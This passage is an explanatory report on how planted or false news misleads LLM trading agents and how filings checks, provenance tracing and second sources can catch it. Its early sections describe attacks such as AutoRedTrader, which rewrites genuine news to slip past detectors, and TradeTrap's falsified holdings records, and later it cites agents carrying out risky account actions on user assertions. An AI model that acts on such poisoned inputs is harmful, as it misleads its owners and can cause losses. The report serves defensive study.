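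Hidden text needs a separate remedy because a web page can hide it in several ways. Only one of four common tools for collecting web pages removed the hidden text, and none standardised the letters by default. Rizvani and colleagues advise news suppliers to store both the raw text and the version readers see, so that investigators can compare them.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that alters genuine news in ways a person could see but might not notice. The program changes a figure, a date, a cause or the organisation involved, then rewrites the item if a detector would probably flag it. It also tracks which changes have affected the agent's decisions and uses those more often. In a simulation with 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023, planted items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved and changed 16 of its 60 decisions (27%).

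That is far below the 62% in Wang and Saxena's benchmark, but the planted items were much less dramatic than an arrest. The attack also wrote biases such as overconfidence into the agent's own instructions, which someone who can only post news couldn't do. Without those biases, it changed 14 of 60 decisions, or 23%.

### Why a changed decision need not lose money

The Bitcoin agent returned 23.5% with genuine news and 22.3% under Liu and colleagues' attack. They also tried three other methods of generating misleading news, which changed 15% to 22% of the agent's decisions. The agent earned more under each of these methods than with genuine news, returning 40% to 53%.

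Wang and Saxena's October study includes a similar result from a two-month simulation with six stocks. Each account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A steady supply of false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than without it. Much of this came from a gain of $4,904 on one stock, Micron, and the median gain was $746. The accounts also took more risk, and their deepest fall from a peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated reports of an arrest cost the accounts $309 on average. A single planted report made little difference.

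In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found a clearer cost. They replayed one October's trading in about 100 large US-listed stocks, with $5,000 of pretend money and no fees. An agent that chose its own tools returned 11.6% with real news but 5.3% with invented stories of crises and breakthroughs, less than half as much. Without news, it returned 7.8%.

A different agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8% with the false stories. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result and credit the fixed sequence with limiting the damage. But elsewhere in the paper, the fixed-sequence agent returns only 0.9% without interference. By that comparison, its return was about six times as high with the false news, so the 5.8% is not good evidence that it resisted the news.

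False records of an agent's own holdings had more extreme effects. Yan and colleagues altered the fixed-sequence agent's records to show that it always held certain shares. It kept selling them, built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61%. The other agent's records were altered so that they never showed the shares it had bought. It kept buying more and returned 9.8%, compared with 7.8% without interference.

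In each of these cases, the false information changed what the agent bought or sold, and later prices determined whether the change paid off. An agent that buys because of a hoax will profit if the market rises. A changed decision may also have no effect on the account, as when an agent decides to sell a stock it doesn't own and the account doesn't allow bets on falling prices. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, repeated reports of an arrest at Microsoft left the account exactly as it would have been without them.

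The simulations also leave out losses that occur when a hoax moves the price. They use historical prices, which could not react to the planted news because no other trader saw it. By contrast, the 2013 tweet about the White House took an estimated $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500 within three minutes. Suppose the agent with 300 shares reads about the arrest after the price has dropped from $100 to $90. It sells, the company denies the story, and the price returns to $100. The owner has lost $3,000, but a simulation with undisturbed prices would show no loss from the sale. If many agents sell at once, they can deepen the fall, as Wang and Saxena found in a simulated market.

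## Breaking a trade down into claims and checking them against filings

An agent can catch some false reports by listing the claims its order depends on and comparing each with a record that whoever wrote the report could not have changed. For a US company's figures, the best record is usually its SEC filings. But an agent can't settle every claim from filings, and the software that reads them makes mistakes.

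### Turning a report into claims

A single report can mix true and false statements. It might say correctly that revenue fell but wrongly that the finance chief resigned. One verdict on the whole report would mislead the agent, so the agent should split the report into claims that are each true or false on their own. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a model to split answers about company reports in this way and to sort the claims into six types, which determine how each claim is checked. For example, software recalculates a profit margin from the figures in a table but compares an ordinary number directly with the filing. Removing the sorting roughly doubled the share of unsupported claims in the final answers.

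Each claim needs enough detail for software to look it up. Suppose an agent holding shares in a manufacturer reads that "third-quarter revenue fell 12%".

| Field | What the agent should record |
|---|---|
| Company | The firm's legal name and its SEC identification number |
| Event or measure | Revenue of the whole company, not of one division |
| Value | A fall of 12% |
| Unit | Percentage change in revenue, measured in US dollars |
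| Period | The three months to 30 September 2026, compared with the same months of 2025 |
| Time of publication | 29 October 2026, 16:05 in New York |

The sentence doesn't name the company, and the fall could be measured against the previous quarter or the previous year. The agent should look for the missing details elsewhere in the report and leave a field blank if it can't find them. If it inferred the company from where the report appears in the news feed, it would repeat the mistake that made reports about "this company" so effective in Wang and Saxena's experiments.

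### Finding the claims that matter

Most claims in a news feed have no effect on the agent's order. To find the ones that do, the agent can repeat its decision with one claim removed or altered and everything else unchanged. If it had planned to sell 300 shares and now sells only 100, or none, the order depends on that claim.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) applies this test to the stored notes of coding agents. Its program checks the notes that affect the proposed action, corrects any that are wrong and has the agent plan again. In 150 coding tasks, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, corrupting one note cut the share of correct and safe results from 81% to 39%. With the program, the share was 93%. Nobody has published a similar trial with trading agents.

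Asking the model which facts it relied on would take less work, but its answer may be wrong. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested models that sort money-laundering alerts. The test removed evidence the models had cited and checked whether their explanations changed accordingly. An ordinary system that retrieves evidence scored 0.57 for faithfulness, and one that also tested its decisions against altered evidence scored 0.76.

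Removing one claim at a time can miss claims that matter. If the agent reads about both a fall in revenue and a lowered forecast, either might be enough to make it sell. Removing either one alone would leave the sale in place, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither matters. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem by altering two premises together when altering each alone makes no difference. Five claims require five single tests and up to ten tests of pairs, each with another call to the model. The agent may also need to repeat each test, since a model's answers can vary from run to run.

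### Three verdicts

For each claim that matters, the check returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or unresolved. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines these verdicts using two sets. E is the set of all situations that fit what the agent has observed, and C is the set of situations in which the claim is true.

- Supported: E ⊆ C. The claim is true in every situation that fits the evidence.
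- Contradicted: E ∩ C = ∅. The claim is true in none of them.
- Unresolved: the claim is true in some and false in others.

An agent can't confirm or rule out a claim that the manufacturer's third-quarter revenue fell 12% from a year earlier if it knows only the revenue for the first nine months of each year. Those totals don't show how much revenue came in the third quarter, so the claim is unresolved.

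A check with only two verdicts would have to count this claim as true or false. Guo and colleagues do not count a claim without evidence as supported, because finding no evidence is different from finding evidence that agrees with the claim. Peng and colleagues' program stops an action if a note that the action depends on remains unresolved. A trading agent can also place a smaller order or delay the trade.

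Writing a claim down can make an agent more careful, but not reliably. Zhao and colleagues asked 27 older agents to take actions such as deactivating an employee's account when the records showed that she was still assigned to a project. The agents went ahead in 67% of runs, but in only 28% when the user had stated that she had no projects. In another set of tasks, the user asked 18 agents to cancel a flight reservation when the search counted two under that name. Adding "there is only one" raised the share that went ahead from 65% to 78%. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never cancelled when the search counted a second reservation. Even so, having ordinary software enforce the verdict is safer than relying on the model to act on it.

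### Checking a 12% fall in revenue

US companies tag the figures in their official financial reports in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which gives each figure's measure, unit and period. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a free service that returns these figures for any company that files them. New figures are typically available within a minute of the filing.

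To check the claim about the manufacturer, the agent looks up the company by its SEC number and finds the latest quarterly report, known as a 10-Q. It then selects the tag the company uses for total revenue and picks the figures whose start and end dates match the two quarters. Suppose the company reported these amounts:

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months to 30 September | $1,200 million | $1,056 million | −12% |
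| Nine months to 30 September | $3,600 million | $3,528 million | −2% |

The calculation for the quarter is

(1,056 − 1,200) / 1,200 = −0.12

The claim is supported. Because the report gave a whole percentage, any fall between 11.5% and 12.5% would also support it. The agent should set this tolerance in advance. Guo and colleagues' detector, a small model trained on GPT-4o's judgements, caught only 71% of false numbers that were within 5% of the true value. About half of its false alarms involved vague wording such as "approximately", and another 31% involved figures that companies had later restated. The agent can reduce false alarms from restatements by taking both quarters from the newest filing, since a 10-Q also shows the same quarter of the previous year.

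An agent that checks a claim against the wrong period can be confidently wrong. The three-month and nine-month figures end on the same day, so an agent that matches only the end date may pick the second row, calculate a fall of 2% and reject a true report. Conversely, if revenue fell 12% last year but has since recovered, an agent that checks a recycled story against last year's filing will find the fall and wrongly approve a sale.

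Mistaking thousands for millions is just as damaging. Suppose last year's filing listed revenue in thousands, as 1,200,000, and this year's lists it in millions, as 1,056. An agent that ignores the headings will calculate a fall of 99.9% and reject a correct news report that revenue fell 12%. If it misreads the units of both figures in the same way, the percentage will still be right, but the amounts will be wrong. Revenue of 1,056,000 in thousands is $1.056 billion, but an agent that reads it as millions will get more than $1 trillion.

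The SEC's data gives amounts in full, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether a figure is in thousands or millions. For example, a sample record in the documentation for sec-edgar-api, a programming tool for the service, shows a figure for the packaging company Bemis as 465700000. But the combined data leaves out figures for single divisions and figures with tags a company created itself. To check a claim about one division's sales, the agent has to open the filing.

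### How VeriFin combines a model with formal rules

Choosing the right tag, period and formula takes some understanding of language, but the final comparison is arithmetic. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, August 2026) therefore splits the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model reads a financial question and proposes a plan that lists the measure, period, units and formula. The software then takes the values from the company's XBRL figures, even if the model read a different number on the page.

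The model can't make up the formula either, and must take it from the question, the filing or a prepared list of financial definitions. Finally, a program called Z3, which determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true, compares the result with the proposed answer. VeriFin accepts the answer if the two match, rejects it if they don't, and abstains if it can't establish a value or a formula.

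Hall and colleagues used VeriFin to check answers from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of questions. Among the accepted answers that they could score, VeriFin's precision was 100% throughout. On one set, a language model acting as judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones from Qwen3-30B, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones.

The other verdicts were less impressive.

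| Set of questions | Answers left undecided, across six models | Rejections of GPT-5.5's answers that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 0–3% | 37 of 40 |
| TAT-DQA (403 questions) | 20–38% | 28 of 41 |
| FinanceBench (67 questions) | 18–51% | 6 of the 11 that could be scored |

Results on XBRLFiling overstate how well VeriFin works, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same relationships between tagged figures that VeriFin uses to find formulas. FinanceBench is probably a better guide to how it handles ordinary questions, although 19 of the 59 measures in VeriFin's list of definitions were written for that benchmark. Some abstentions occurred because the answering model gave no usable number. In several others, the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin could not connect them to the terms in the question.

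A trader should trust VeriFin's acceptances more than its rejections. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every XBRLFiling question correctly, so there were few wrong answers to reject, and most of VeriFin's rejections were mistakes. With Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker model, only 50 of 510 rejections were mistaken. If most news reports are true, as most of GPT-5.5's answers were, many of the reports that such a check rejected would be true.

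Some of the mistaken rejections happened because VeriFin checked answers against figures for the wrong period. In one case, it compared a correct answer about the 2025 financial year with figures for 2026, so Z3 did its arithmetic correctly but on the wrong numbers.

### Wrong answers with genuine quotations

Many agents will read the text of a filing instead of its XBRL tags. A simple safeguard is to make the model quote the line that contains its number, so software can confirm the line is in the filing. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, November 2026) measured how well this check catches errors, using a benchmark called Filing-Evidence. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies, and the correct answers come from the companies' XBRL tags.

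Nandula tested ten open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each had to give a number, its scale, the page and an exact quotation. A program then checked whether the model had been given that page, whether the quotation appeared there and whether the quotation contained the number. Depending on the model and the settings, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong and still passed every check.

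When the models answered once, without extended reasoning, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit. In another 30%, the model took a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column. For example, one question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The line contained four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the line perfectly but chose −2,874 instead of the correct answer, 3,145.

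Giving a model a second try after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For four models, it clearly increased that number, because a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong figure. Extended reasoning reduced these errors for all five of the ranked models that offered it, though the drop for one of them could have been chance.

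Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the check would still miss the ones they made. Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units. For figures with standard tags, an agent can avoid much of the problem by taking the number from XBRL.

### False alarms on correct accounts

Another approach is to show a model a company's accounts and ask whether the numbers are consistent. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this in May with simplified accounts from 43 large US companies and 62 versions in which one number had been changed. Nine of the fourteen model runs wrongly flagged 95–100% of the correct accounts. Seven of those nine, including runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set of accounts, so catching all the altered versions doesn't show that they could tell altered accounts from correct ones.

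The models' arithmetic was usually right. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because current assets totalled $35.0 billion. The $35.0 billion included other assets that the simplified accounts did not list, so the verdict on that total should have been unresolved, not contradicted.

Panda's instructions probably made this worse. They listed simplified accounting relationships to check, which may have encouraged the models to assume the visible items were complete. The false alarm rates therefore apply to this prompt and may be lower with a better one. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same instructions, caught every altered number and raised no false alarms. However, some of those numbers had telltale decimals, and when Panda rounded them as a real company would, the model caught 79%.

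Fixed rules have a similar trade-off. A program that checked 15 relationships raised no false alarms but caught only about 53% of the errors in the full benchmark. When it checked 30, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts, because some of the added rules relied on items that were not shown.

### Claims that filings cannot settle

Filings can't settle many of the claims that move markets, even if an agent reads them perfectly. A chief executive's arrest an hour ago won't appear in last quarter's report. Companies generally have four business days to file notice of a major event, so the lack of a filing in the first hour isn't evidence that a news report is false. Companies also often announce their results in a press release before they file the tagged report. Until they file it, the agent may have only ordinary tables to read, and it could misread a unit or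 column.

Rumours are even harder to check, because a company in takeover talks may file nothing until it reaches a deal, so the lack of a filing doesn't show whether the rumour is true. If management forecasts a 5% rise in sales, a filing can confirm only that it made the forecast, so the agent should record the claim as "management predicted a 5% rise in sales".

Framing can also mislead an agent when the figures are right. The manufacturer's filing, if genuine, would confirm the 12% fall in revenue. But it might not show whether revenue fell because customers are leaving for a rival, as a report could suggest, or because the company sold a division. A revenue figure also cannot determine whether "collapse" is a fair description.

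### Judging a report from its text alone

When no filing settles a claim, a developer might ask the model whether the report looks false. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested 14 models on this in January. They had GPT-4.1 alter 2025 news about US stocks in one of four ways: by reversing the direction of a claim, changing a number, strengthening the tone or inventing a cause. Human reviewers checked the results, leaving 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs.

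When given one paragraph at a time, the best model correctly identified it as genuine or altered 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5.2 was correct 45.7% of the time. Showing the models a few examples first helped a little, but none reached 60%. Some models rejected genuine forecasts because they could not verify them, and accepted invented figures written in the style of a news agency.

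When given both the original and the altered version, most models correctly named the kind of alteration in 85–98% of cases. This task was easier in one respect, since the models didn't have to detect whether anything had changed. Still, the gap suggests that the main limitation was the lack of an original to compare against, rather than an inability to understand the text.

Training models on this benchmark improves their accuracy, but the improvement may not extend to new stories. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, trained Qwen2.5 models on examples from the benchmark and reached 95–96% accuracy in a competition. The fakes these models missed were concentrated among stories with neither the original nor the altered version in the training data. Many other test stories had evidently appeared in that data in some form, so the models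 may have been comparing the text with a version they had already seen.

Hoang and Nguyen give the example of two headlines about the hotel company Hilton that are identical except for one figure. In one, Hilton's shares are up 11.2% since its last earnings report, and in the other they are up 0.6%. Both figures are plausible, so a model that has seen neither headline before would need the share prices to tell which is true.

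## Checking where a report came from

Nobody can tell from the wording which of the two Hilton headlines is true, and many false reports concern events that no filing covers yet. An agent can still run a provenance check, which traces a report to its first publisher and confirms that the publisher issued it, along with the original time and wording. The check can expose an impostor or an old story, but it can't show that a genuine publisher got the facts right.

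### Four steps back to the publisher

Suppose an agent that holds 300 shares in a manufacturer finds a headline on a news website: "Chief executive arrested, company confirms".

The agent first looks for the original publisher. The website may have copied the story from another site, which summarised a news agency's report, which quoted a press release. The agent follows the links and credits back until it reaches an item that does not rely on an earlier publication. Since this headline cites the company, that item should be a statement from the company. If it is an anonymous post, the agent has still not established whether the company confirmed the story.

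Software should log every page the agent opens, because a model's citations are a poor record of where its claims came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and found that 14% to 53% of the claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported by pages that the chatbot's search returned but the chatbot didn't cite.

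Next, the agent checks that the report came from the source it names. Anyone can copy a company's name and logo, so the agent compares the web address or account name with a list its owner prepared in advance. It should not rely on an address given in the report, since a forger would supply a fake one. Then it opens the original page instead of relying on the copy.

The third step is to read the original publication time. A story can have many dates: when the event happened, when the first publisher released the story, when an editor last updated it, when another site copied it and when the agent found it. The agent needs the first publisher's original release date. If that date is missing, the agent should leave the field blank, because filling in today's date would make an old story look new.

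Finally, the agent compares the text it received with the original page. A copy may omit the word "allegedly" or introduce a wrong figure. The comparison is simple for direct quotations. *TRACER* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, requires each source passage to come entirely from the output of the tool call that the agent cites. It also makes the agent record whether its sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from the passage.

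Nandula's tests with filings showed that matching a number alone is not enough. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) measured a similar problem in papers written by AI research agents. A checker that looked only for the value accepted 87–95% of the claims that had the wrong source or none. Comparing the surrounding context as well raised the share of accepted claims that were correct from 77% to 92%. However, this stricter checker accepted only 60% of the claims that had a valid source.

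If the headline passes all four steps, the agent knows that the company announced the arrest, at a certain time and in certain words.

### Channels an agent can authenticate in 2026

How much of this an agent can do depends on where the report first appeared.

| Channel | What the agent can confirm | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Official filings | Which account filed a document, and when | Yes, and free for US companies |
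| Company websites and social media accounts | That a page or post came from the company's own address or account | Yes, if the owner lists the addresses first |
| Licensed newswires | That an item came through the agency's own feed | Yes, for subscribers |
| Signed photos and video (C2PA) | Who signed a file, and whether it has changed since | Partly, since most images have no signature |
| Cryptographic proof of a web page | That a website served a certain text to someone else | Software exists, but ordinary news feeds don't include such proofs |

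A newswire delivers its stories to subscribers over a connection that requires a login, so a stranger can't add a headline to the feed by posting on X. But many wires carry press releases alongside their own reporting. The agent has to tell the two apart, because the wire may not have checked what a release says.

C2PA is a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed record to each file. The record contains a history of edits and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) lists ways these signatures can fail, including stolen keys, software bugs and an attacker taking over the signing system. A more common problem is that most genuine photos have no record, and websites often remove the record when they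 process an image. An agent therefore can't treat a missing record as evidence of a fake.

Cryptographic proof of a web page is useful when the agent did not open the page itself. An agent that visits sec.gov over a secure connection can be confident that the text came from the SEC, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because both ends of the connection hold the same encryption keys and the agent could have forged the record. TLSNotary, an open-source project, splits the agent's keys between the agent and a second party, so the agent can't forge the record alone. This could help when a data supplier passes on a page that has since changed or disappeared. If the page is still online, opening it is simpler.

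*Civilizational Metamaterials* also describes SCITT, a standard under which an institution submits signed statements to a public log and receives a receipt for each. Entries can't be removed from the log, so the institution can't later deny what it signed. But a corrupt or incompetent institution can still put a valid signature on a false statement. All of these methods share that limit, because a signature proves only who sent a message.

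### How seven false reports got published

Mark Jakob had bet that shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, would fall. Instead they rose, and by 24 August 2000 he had a paper loss of more than $97,000. That evening he emailed a press release in Emulex's name to Internet Wire, a distributor of press releases where he used to work. Internet Wire issued it at 9:30 the next morning (SEC, 2000). In the release, Jakob claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss.

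A news service ran a headline about a false Emulex press release at 10:13, and the company's share price fell by almost $61 in 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. Mark Jakob, who wrote the release, made more than $241,000. Several news organisations had republished it before the price fell, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, so a reader would have found the story in more than one place.

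In May 2015, a false takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's own filing system. The bidder called itself PTG Capital Partners, a name close to that of TPG Capital, a real investment firm that investors had already linked with Avon. Avon's shares rose 20%, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*.

Fortune's *SEC enables Avon stock scam and doesn't seem to care* (2015) explains how an outsider could do this. Filing as Avon required Avon's private codes and password, but bidders also have to file documents about companies they don't own, and these appear under the target's ticker symbol. Anyone with an EDGAR username and password could file one, and the SEC did not verify who held those credentials. About an hour and a half later, Avon announced that it had received no offer and could not confirm that PTG existed. The SEC traced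 the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria (SEC, 2015), and later dropped PTG from its lawsuit because the firm was fictitious. Since September 2025, the SEC has required each person who files to log in with individual credentials and a second form of authentication. This should make filers easier to trace, but it doesn't check whether a bid is real.

Two other hoaxes came from genuine accounts that attackers had taken over. Wang and Saxena recount that a group called the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account on 23 April 2013 and posted the tweet about explosions at the White House. On 9 January 2024, an attacker took over the phone number linked to the SEC's X account and used the account to announce that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The price of bitcoin jumped, then dropped when the SEC denied the news. The SEC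 did approve the funds the next day, so an agent that checked the claim then would have found it true.

Other hoaxers used impostor accounts. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the blue tick, which had previously shown that it had verified an account holder's identity. Somebody bought one for an account in the name of Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. In May 2023, accounts with blue ticks, including one whose name suggested a link to the news agency Bloomberg, spread a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon.

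In September 2008, a genuine but outdated article set off a sell-off in United Airlines shares. The *Chicago Tribune* had correctly reported the airline's bankruptcy in 2002. Six years later the article resurfaced, without its date, on the website of a sister newspaper in Florida. Google's news service listed it as new, and an investment newsletter passed it on to users of Bloomberg's terminals. United's shares lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading.

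| False report | Checks it would have passed | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | The headline leads back to a real press release on a real wire, with the same text and a correct time | Asking Emulex whether it issued the release |
| United Airlines, 2008 | The publisher is real and the text is accurate | Finding the original publication date |
| Associated Press, 2013 | The tweet came from the agency's own account | Looking for the story on the agency's newswire |
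| Avon, 2015 | The document is on EDGAR | Looking up who filed it, and whether that firm exists |
| Eli Lilly, 2022 | The account has the company's name and a blue tick | Comparing the account with the one Lilly's website links to |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Accounts with blue ticks and familiar-sounding names carry the image | Tracing the image to the account that first posted it |
| SEC, 2024 | The post came from the SEC's own account | Looking for the approval on the SEC's website |

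Wang and Saxena conclude that checking the source label alone would probably have passed the four hoaxes they replayed to models (Emulex, the Associated Press, Lilly and the Pentagon). The four-step check would have exposed the two impostor accounts and the old United story. It would still have passed Emulex and both hijacked accounts, because the channel was genuine and the text had not changed.

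To catch hijacked accounts, an agent has to look for the same statement on another channel belonging to the same organisation. Someone who steals a social media password usually can't also publish on the victim's website or newswire. If the statement is missing there, the claim is unconfirmed but not disproved, since organisations don't publish everywhere at once. A news agency may tweet about a real explosion several minutes before its full story appears, and an agent that waits for the story will trade late. Denials can take longer. Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex 59 minutes after the false release came out, and Avon took about 90 minutes to issue a denial.

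Confirming a report through a second channel doesn't help if the organisation that issued it is lying or mistaken. A company that inflates its revenue will put the same false figure in its filing, on its website and in its press release, and all three will be authentic.

### Source checks in 15 published designs

Few designers of trading agents seem to have planned for any of this. Wang and Saxena collected 127 candidate papers from 2023 to 2026 for *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, read 40 in full and kept the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to rate.

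They rated each design's defences against false information by looking for four features in its paper:

- a record of each item's source, time and authentication
- a rule that at least two independent sources must confirm market-moving news before a trade
- a vote, ranking or similar method for combining several analyses
- curated or simulated inputs in place of raw news.

A design earned full credit only if it had both the source record and the two-source rule. Any one of the four features earned partial credit.

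None of the 15 papers described either the source record or the two-source rule. Seven designs earned no credit and eight earned partial credit. Of those eight, six combined the opinions of several analysts or signals, and two used curated or simulated inputs. Even partial credit may be generous, because a vote among analyst programs that all read the same forged press release would not show who wrote it.

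The ratings look fairly reliable. Two people separately scored every design on nine measures, including protection against false information, and agreed on 126 of 135 scores. Most of their disagreements were about other measures, such as limits on losses. Wang and Saxena attribute most of the disagreements to one rater not being a specialist in agent design. When they gave ChatGPT's research tool the same definitions and five of the designs, its ratings differed from the human ones in 24 of 45 cases, including two of the five ratings for protection against false information.

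A paper can omit a feature that the program has, so Wang and Saxena also examined the seven designs with published code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each program three times, and a separate review settled differences between the readings. Two designs, FinMem and FinAgent, moved from no credit to partial credit on false information, but no design earned full credit.

The audit covers academic prototypes, and none of the seven published programs could place an order. It did not examine commercial products such as Robinhood's agents, which may have source checks that these designs lack. Still, the most popular of the 15 designs, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who connects it to a brokerage account will have to add a source check.

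### Keeping the right source attached to each claim

An agent that reads a dozen items can lose track of which one a claim came from. It might write that "according to the company's filing, police arrested the chief executive", when the filing gives only the executive's name and the claim about the arrest comes from a forum post. A checker that pools everything the agent read will find support for the arrest and approve the sentence.

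Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, describe a program that looks for this mistake. It starts with the agent's answer and a log of what each tool returned, with every source kept separate. The program then works in five stages:

1. It splits the answer into single claims.
2. For each claim, it picks the source whose text is closest in meaning.
3. A small language model judges whether that source supports the claim, and a stricter rule checks that numbers, dates and names of units appear in the source.
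4. It compares the source it picked with the one the agent named or implied.
5. It blocks the whole answer if any claim fails.

Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on the logs of a medical agent that consulted patients' records and research papers. On 361 claims set aside for the final test, it blocked 99% of those it should have, but only 67% of its blocks were correct. It therefore wrongly blocked about 67 of the 222 properly supported claims, a false positive rate of 30%.

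ProvenanceGuard scored 0.80 out of 1 on a combined measure of catching bad claims without blocking good ones, against 0.78 for MiniCheck, the best of the checkers that ignore sources. With only 40 logs in the test, that difference could easily be chance. ProvenanceGuard's advantage is that it also names the source, which MiniCheck can't do.

It named the right source for 86% of the claims. In a harder test with many similar sources, that figure fell to 50%, and it identified both the source and how the source related to the claim only 23% of the time. Its accuracy at naming the source was lowest, at 39%, when the candidates covered the same topic but belonged to the wrong patient or chart. A trading agent often faces the same problem, because two quarterly reports from one company look much alike.

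The program also caught all 50 errors in which Alvarez and colleagues had deliberately credited a fact from a patient's chart to the research literature, or the reverse. Charts and research papers are very different, however, so telling a press release from a news story that repeats it would probably be harder.

ProvenanceGuard checks whether a source says what the agent claims it says, not whether the source is true. If an agent writes "a forum post reports an arrest" and the post does report one, the claim passes. This check is still useful because a later rule can block a sale of 300 shares that was based on a forum post only if the agent has recorded that the claim came from one.

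A newer tool, *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), also often raises false alarms. It compares what an agent writes with receipts from the tools the agent used. It judged 93% of 250 benchmark cases correctly. On 60 live runs, it caught 96% of the problems but wrongly flagged 38% of the sound cases. If these rates carried over to trading, letting either program veto orders on its own might block about a third of the sound ones.

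Sources can also get lost when one agent passes its findings to another, as in designs with separate analyst and trader agents. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests each hand-off by checking that the claim arrives in a readable format, with the same source, the same evidence, the same verdict on whether it has support, and a correct history of which agents handled it. An invented claim with an invented source would still pass these checks if every agent copied it accurately.

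Ordinary software can make these comparisons as long as the record stays separate from the prose. A claim becomes much harder to trace once an agent has paraphrased it, merged it with others and stored it in memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as an open problem for long tasks. A trading agent can avoid part of the problem by storing a link to the original item with every note and reopening the item before it trades.

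### Whether models heed a source label

Even a correct label such as "unverified social media post" helps only if it changes what the agent does. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* by changing only the label. They used 450 tasks from areas such as retail, travel and file handling, in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its details. They added to each task a statement that contradicted the right answer, and labelled it either a trusted current record or an untrusted outside note. The prompt also explained which sources the agent could rely on.

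Across five open-weight models, the agents made the wrong choice 6.7% of the time before the statement was added, 9.5% when it was marked untrusted, and 12.2% when it was marked trusted. So marking the statement untrusted rather than trusted reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

With the policy, the untrusted statement led to errors in 9.5% of choices, down from 14.9% without it. Most of that improvement came from Mistral Small 3.2, whose errors fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite made errors in 27–28% of choices with or without the policy.

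An untrusted item can also mislead a model only after better evidence disappears. In one task, a customer had authorised two bags, while an old note listed four. The small model Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the customer's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old note as well, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. A trading agent could make the same mistake if it lost access to a company's filings and had only a rumour to use.

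These rates come from tasks that Liao and colleagues designed to be difficult, and from models much weaker than today's best, so they don't predict how often a current trading agent would make mistakes. They are still a reason not to rely on labels alone. Software can remove an item that fails the provenance check before it reaches the model, or refuse any order that depends on it. The software should also attach the labels itself, since a forger can write "trusted source" at the top of a fake report.

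## Looking for a second, independent source

A genuine publisher can still be wrong, so an agent should also look for a second source that confirms the claim and did not get it from the first. News outlets often repeat each other, so a second report of the same story may add a great deal of evidence or almost none.

### How much a second report adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on the difference. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

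posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Take the agent that holds 300 shares and reads a post about the chief executive's arrest. Suppose 20% of such posts are true, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The agent then finds the story at a second outlet, which would carry it with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false:

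0.25 × (0.8 / 0.05) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%, so the second report has turned an unlikely story into a likely one.

Now suppose the outlet often copies what others publish, and would carry a false report with a probability of 0.6:

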